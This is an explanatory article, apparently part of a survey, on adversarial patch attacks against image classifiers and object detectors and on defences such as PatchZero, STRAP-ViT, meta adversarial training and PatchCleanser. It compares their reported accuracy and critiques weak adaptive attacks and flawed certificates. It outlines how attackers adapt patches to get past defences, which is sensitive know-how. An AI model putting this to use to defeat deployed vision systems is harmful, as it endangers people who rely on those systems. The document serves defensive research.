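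In 2010, the artist Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle, a set of make-up and hair styles meant to defeat face detection, but Assodigitale reports that he now warns that those looks no longer work. People who buy such designs may get no warning when they stop working, because a camera's software can change without any visible sign. The camera also keeps recording even when the detector misses the wearer, so a person who later searches the footage can still find them, and a bold pattern makes that easier.

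## Which defences survive an attacker who knows them?

A program that blurs every rough-looking area of a picture before it reaches the classifier may stop nearly all patches, because most patches are rough. But an attacker who knows about the blurring can include it in the optimisation and search for a patch that still works when blurred. Researchers call an attack designed with full knowledge of the defence an adaptive attack.

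A defence may score well against an older attack only because nobody has yet designed an attack against that defence. Even an adaptive attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, since a more skilful attacker might do better, and establishing a lower limit requires a proof.

### Three older defences under white-box attack

Yu and colleagues compared their norm clipping with three other defences on ResNet-50 and adapted the attack to each one.

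- Local Gradient Smoothing suppresses areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. The gradient can pass through this step, so the researchers included it when they computed the patch.
- Digital Watermarking uses a saliency map to find the most influential part of the picture, then erases it. Erasing blocks the gradient, so the researchers applied the step when running the network forwards and ignored it when working backwards.
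- PatchGuard looks for a small window of suspiciously strong features and masks it. The researchers computed patches directly against the modified network.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet.

| Defence | Clean images | Brown and colleagues' patch | Karmon and colleagues' patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 69.8% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Digital Watermarking | 42.4% | 32.3% | 32.7% |
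| PatchGuard | 67.0% | 33.8% | 31.6% |

Local Gradient Smoothing was almost useless, because a patch doesn't need sharp changes between pixels to work. Digital Watermarking held up better, but it often erased the object itself, lowering accuracy on clean pictures by about 34 percentage points. Its 32.3% result under attack may overstate its robustness, because an attacker who ignores the erasing step when computing the gradient gets only a rough estimate.

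Yu and colleagues ran the comparison, and their own defence came first, with 59.6%. The comparison particularly disadvantages PatchGuard, which is meant for networks with small receptive fields. They applied it to an ordinary ResNet-50, where a patch can influence features well outside the masked window.

### Detecting and erasing the patch

Newer defences of this kind train a network to find the patch. *PatchZero*, by Xu, Xiao and colleagues, uses one that estimates whether each pixel belongs to a patch. It paints over the suspicious pixels, and a thin border around them in case the detector missed the edge, with the average colour of the dataset. The result then goes to an unmodified classifier. Erasing works very well if the detector makes no mistakes. When the researchers supplied the exact location of each patch, accuracy was 81.4%, almost the same as on clean pictures.

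An adaptive attacker has to find a patch that misleads the classifier and also escapes the detector. The detector's output switches abruptly from "clean" to "patch" at a score of 0.5, so it gives the attacker no useful gradient to follow. Xu and colleagues replaced the switch with a smooth S-shaped curve, but only when computing gradients. They also used this attack to train the detector, which learned first from patches aimed at the classifier alone, then from patches aimed at both networks and recomputed at every step.

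Xu and colleagues tested PatchZero on ImageNet with image-specific patches covering 2% of the picture. The attack reduced an undefended ResNet-50's accuracy from 81.6% to 14.4%. With PatchZero, accuracy was 75.6% when the attacker ignored the detector and 55.5% when the attacker adapted to it. The adaptive attack took 100 steps, while Gu and colleagues used 10,000 for their single-square patches, so a longer attack might reduce accuracy further.

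Small errors by the detector can substantially reduce accuracy. On a collection of aerial photographs, it found 98.8% of the patch pixels under an adaptive attack, but accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 87.2% when the researchers supplied the patch's exact location. They suspect that the few missed pixels at the patch's border caused the difference. The detector also missed patches whose texture resembled the background, and erasing a patch could not help when the patch covered the main object.

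ODDR, a later defence presented in 2025, looks for unusual regions without being trained on patches. According to *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), it divides the picture into segments, flags those whose features differ statistically from the rest, and simplifies their content instead of blanking them out. The paper lists ODDR's accuracy on ImageNet as 74.3% against a patch of 40 by 40 pixels (about 3% of the picture). It doesn't mention an attack adapted to ODDR, so this figure is more comparable to PatchZero's 75.6% than to its 55.5%.

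### Changing suspicious tokens in STRAP-ViT

Smoothed Attention weakens a patch by evening out a transformer's attention weights. STRAP-ViT instead alters suspicious tokens before they reach the first attention layer, and needs no training. It converts the numbers in each token into a probability distribution $p$ with softmax and compares this with $q$, the average distribution at the same position in clean pictures. The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

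$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = H\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, if they do not overlap. The program picks the $K$ tokens with the highest scores and applies a random combination of three transformations, which shrink extreme values and flatten peaks.

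Chattopadhyay and colleagues set $K$ between 2 and 8 and say that the altered tokens need to cover at least half the patch. Covering half of a 40 by 40 pixel patch takes at least four tokens of 16 by 16 pixels. A higher $K$ also damages more of a clean picture.

STRAP-ViT reportedly restores almost all the accuracy lost to a patch attack. On ViT-B/16, Brown and colleagues' patch reduced ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 3.6%, and STRAP-ViT raised it back to 78.8%. Accuracy on clean pictures was 80.1% with the defence. On a DINOv2 model under the same attack, the defence raised accuracy from 7.2% to 83.9%.

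These tests used ready-made patches, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. They kept the patch's score below the highest score of any clean token and optimised the patch to survive all three transformations. The attack lowered accuracy by at most 15% from the clean baseline, which would leave ViT-B/16 at roughly 65% to 68%. They give no table, patch size or number of optimisation steps for this experiment.

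The attack also seems weaker than it could have been. A patch token that ranks second satisfies the attacker's limit, but it would still be altered if the defence changes the four highest-scoring tokens. The researchers argue that random transformations make an adaptive attack very difficult, but randomness alone offers little assurance because expectation over transformation is designed to find patterns that survive random changes.

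Errors in the tables are another reason for caution. One top-five accuracy is 100.3%, and the results for two, three and four patches exactly match those for a different attack that uses a single patch. The comparison with other defences also lists Local Gradient Smoothing at 70.6%, although it kept only 1.0% in Yu and colleagues' white-box test. The models differ, but a gap that large probably has more to do with how the attacker treated the defence. STRAP-ViT may well help, but these results don't appear to include a serious attack by anyone outside the team.

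### Training the network on patches

Adversarial training adds patches to the training images and teaches the network to give the correct label anyway. The defence is part of the network's weights, so an ordinary white-box attack on the trained network is adaptive.

Training against patches takes a lot of computation because the program has to compute new patches as the network changes. Defense against Occlusion Attacks reduces this computation by using a simpler simulated attack during training. Yu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. It raised accuracy under attack from 28.1% to 46.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 94.1% to 93.4%. Adding norm clipping raised accuracy under attack to 68.0%. They considered the training too computationally demanding to repeat on ImageNet.

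Universal patches make the problem worse, since computing even one takes many pictures and many steps. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, avoided starting again each time. A network changes only slightly from one training step to the next, so a patch that worked a moment ago is a good starting point for a new one. Their program keeps a collection of 1,000 patches, each with its own target class and step size. For every training picture, it does the following:

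1. Try five patches from the collection at random positions and keep the most damaging one.
2. Improve that patch with five gradient steps against the current network.
3. Train the network to classify the picture correctly with the improved patch in it.
4. Move the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved version.

If a stored pixel is 0.40 and the same pixel in the improved patch is 0.60, the new stored value is 0.45. The stored patches therefore adapt as the network changes, without depending too heavily on any one picture.

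Metzen and colleagues tested the method on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 64-pixel-wide images, with universal patches covering 14% of each image. They ran four attacks. One started the patch from random pixels, one started it from a piece of a photograph, one restricted it to smooth patterns, and one transferred patches from other models. The last column gives accuracy under the attack that reduced it most.

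| Training | Clean images | Patches started from random pixels | Worst of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55% | 3% | 2% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 57% | 6% | 6% |
| Universal adversarial training | 49% | 41% | 9% |
| Meta adversarial training | 59% | 56% | 53% |

Testing a defence against only one attack can be misleading. Universal adversarial training, an earlier method that updates a single patch along with the network, kept 41% accuracy against patches that started from random pixels but only 9% in the worst case. The network had learned to resist little beyond the kind of patch used in training. Meta adversarial training had a milder version of the same problem when its stored patches started from random pixels, and its worst-case accuracy fell to 23%.

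Meta adversarial training did not reduce the network's accuracy on clean pictures. Under the worst of the four attacks, the network's accuracy was only two percentage points below what the standard network achieved on clean pictures. But the pictures are small, and an attack that wasn't tested could still succeed.

### How masking can prove that a patch is harmless

Certified defences rely on a proof that covers every patch within stated limits, rather than on a search for better attacks. PatchGuard, an early example, uses small receptive fields to limit how many features a patch can reach, so a program can calculate the worst effect of any values in those features. This lowers accuracy, because each feature vector is based on very little of the picture. According to *PatchCleanser*, PatchGuard's best version classified 54.6% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly and certified 26.0% against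 a square patch covering 2% of the picture.

PatchCleanser works with any classifier because it only covers parts of the input picture. Its masks are placed so that any allowed patch is completely covered by at least one of them. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224, the default is 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels, arranged in six rows and six columns that start 33 pixels apart (slightly less for the last row and column). A patch that extends past the right edge of one mask must start at least 33 pixels from that mask's left edge. The next mask has already started by that point, so the patch cannot fall between the two.

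The proof needs one condition, which a program can check on a clean picture $x$ with the correct label $y$:

$$f(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for every pair of masks } m_0, m_1$$

The classifier $f$ must give the right answer whichever two masks cover the picture, including two in the same place. Suppose a picture of a dog meets this condition, and an attacker then adds a patch that makes the classifier answer "toaster". The defence works in two rounds:

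1. It classifies 36 copies of the patched picture, each with one mask. One mask covers the whole patch, and that copy yields "dog", so the copies cannot all agree on a wrong answer. If they all agree, the defence returns their answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each copy with a minority answer and adds every mask in turn as a second mask.
3. If the first mask had already covered the patch, the condition guarantees that all the two-mask copies yield "dog". They agree, so the defence returns "dog".
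4. If the first mask had missed the patch, one of the second masks covers it and that copy yields "dog". A wrong minority answer therefore can't win unanimous support, and the defence discards it.
5. If no minority answer passes, the defence returns the majority answer from the first round. This must be "dog", since otherwise "dog" would have been a minority answer and passed.

The argument holds no matter how the attacker chose the pixels. It therefore covers both universal and image-specific patches, even if the attacker knows every mask and every weight.

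With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean pictures correctly and certified 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the picture. With a ResNet, it classified 81.6% correctly and certified 53.0%. PatchZero kept 55.5% accuracy under attack on a network similar to the ResNet, but a better attack could lower that figure. PatchCleanser's certified figures hold against any attack that uses a patch within its limits.

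### What the guarantee assumes

The defender has to choose a maximum patch size in advance. With PatchCleanser's usual 36 masks, the certified share falls from 62.1% for a 2% patch to 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, and to 20.5% for a patch half the width and height of the picture. This drop matters because universal patches tend to be large. Shao's patches had to be 64 by 64 pixels to fool ViT-B/16 in most pictures. If the real patch is larger than the defender assumed, it may not fit under any mask, and the proof no longer applies.

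The patch's shape also affects how well masking defences work. A square patch 32 pixels wide spans about 45 pixels in each direction when rotated by 45 degrees, so the masks have to allow for the extra width. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, PatchCleanser certified 68.2% of them against a square covering 1% of the picture, but 49.8% against any rectangle of that area, from a thin strip to a square.

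The basic version also assumes a single patch. To handle two, it replaces each mask with a pair of masks, and certification has to check four masks at a time. In the same test, the certified share was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each and 63.2% against one patch of 2%.

The masking takes time. A clean picture usually needs only the first 36 classifications, but the worst-case number grows with the square of the number of masks. *PatchCleanser* reports an average of 672 milliseconds per picture in the most accurate setting. A faster setting takes 79 milliseconds, but it uses larger masks and its certified share is only 44.3%. In Xu and colleagues' timing test, PatchCleanser took 758 minutes to process ImageNet's validation set, compared with 12 for PatchZero and 8 for an undefended ResNet-50.

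### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

The highest recent figure comes from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reports 84.5% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures and 75.5% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image, using one round of masking. Its masks cover every possible patch location six times. If the predictions for the masked copies differ, the program returns a class that appears exactly six times, or the majority class if there is none.

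*CertMask* proves that the masks cover the patch as often as intended, but not that the vote then gives the right answer, which a certificate requires. Suppose the six copies without the patch yield "dog". If the attacker can make one more copy yield "dog" and all the others "toaster", then "dog" appears seven times, the rule about six does not apply, and "toaster" wins the majority. Such a patch may be hard to find, but the proof would have to rule it out. CertMask's 75.5% is therefore not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

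The saving in computation is also smaller than it appears from a single round. By the paper's formula, six-fold coverage with the masks used for a 2% patch requires 1,176 masks, while PatchCleanser's 36 masks form at most 1,296 ordered pairs.

Other methods have not clearly overtaken PatchCleanser. Lyu and colleagues cite a better way of training the classifier to cope with masks, which reached 82.4% clean and 64.9% certified accuracy. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) reran PatchCURE, a more efficient descendant of PatchCleanser, and obtained 81.4% clean and 53.4% certified accuracy with a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. They also list three smoothing defences, which classify many partial views of the picture and combine the answers. These had clean accuracy of 69.3% to 71.4% and certified accuracy of 38.3% to 41.4%.

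### Certifying a picture that may already contain a patch

PatchCleanser's certificates apply to clean test pictures with known labels. A camera in use has no known labels, and its pictures may already contain a patch. The defence could use the classifier's own answer in place of the correct label and check whether every masked copy agrees with it. Zhou and colleagues show that, if the clean picture was certified, this check never certifies a patched version that fools the classifier. For example, if a patch makes the classifier call a dog a "toaster", the copy whose mask covers the patch still yields "dog", so the check fails even if the defence goes on to recover "dog".

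The MRCert method uses up to four masks at once to distinguish clean pictures from those with one or two patches. It certifies its answer if no single further patch could change it. Such a patch could restore the original pixels, so a certified answer must match the answer for the clean picture. The attacker's patch therefore has not affected the result, although the classifier may have been wrong about the clean picture too.

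On 500 ImageNet pictures with real attack patches of 32 by 32 pixels, MRCert returned a correct, certified answer for 24.8%. PatchCURE certified none, but it recovered the right label for 62.2%, compared with 49.0% for MRCert. On clean pictures, MRCert's accuracy was 81.3%, but only 15.6% of the pictures were both classified correctly and sure to receive a certificate after any allowed attack. Certifying the 50,000 validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each.

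Some defences guarantee only that they will raise an alarm, which is easier than guaranteeing a correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of guarantee to pictures that the classifier gets wrong or whose masked copies receive different labels. An alarm is useful at a staffed checkpoint, but an attacker can trigger alarms on purpose, which could leave a driverless car with no usable answer.

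### Protecting object detectors

Detectors are harder to certify, because the defence has to protect every object's box as well as its label. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) took an intermediate step by extending PatchCleanser to classifiers that list all the objects in a picture. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and certifies the answers, so it can guarantee that a picture contains a person but not where the person is. For boxes, DetectorGuard uses a network with small receptive fields to estimate where objects are, and raises an alarm if this estimate disagrees with the detector's output. Xu and colleagues point out that DetectorGuard can reveal an attack but doesn't undo it.

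PatchZero and meta adversarial training can also protect detectors, but the evidence for them comes from testing them against attacks, not from a proof. Xu and colleagues tested PatchZero on the detector Faster R-CNN, using photographs from PASCAL VOC and patches of 120 by 120 pixels. The attack lowered average precision from 49.2% to 6.5%. PatchZero restored it to 41.5% when the attacker ignored the defence and to 35.1% when the attacker adapted to it. Knowing the exact location of every patch would have given 43.0%, so when the attacker ignored the defence, most of the remaining loss came from the patches covering objects.

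Metzen and colleagues applied their method, meta adversarial training, to a YOLOv3 traffic-light detector. A universal patch covering 0.45% of the picture reduced the standard detector's mAP from 0.41 to 0.09, mostly by making it report lights that weren't there. The best version trained with their method also scored 0.41 on clean images, and it scored 0.38 under attack. The patches that still caused false detections often looked like traffic lights.
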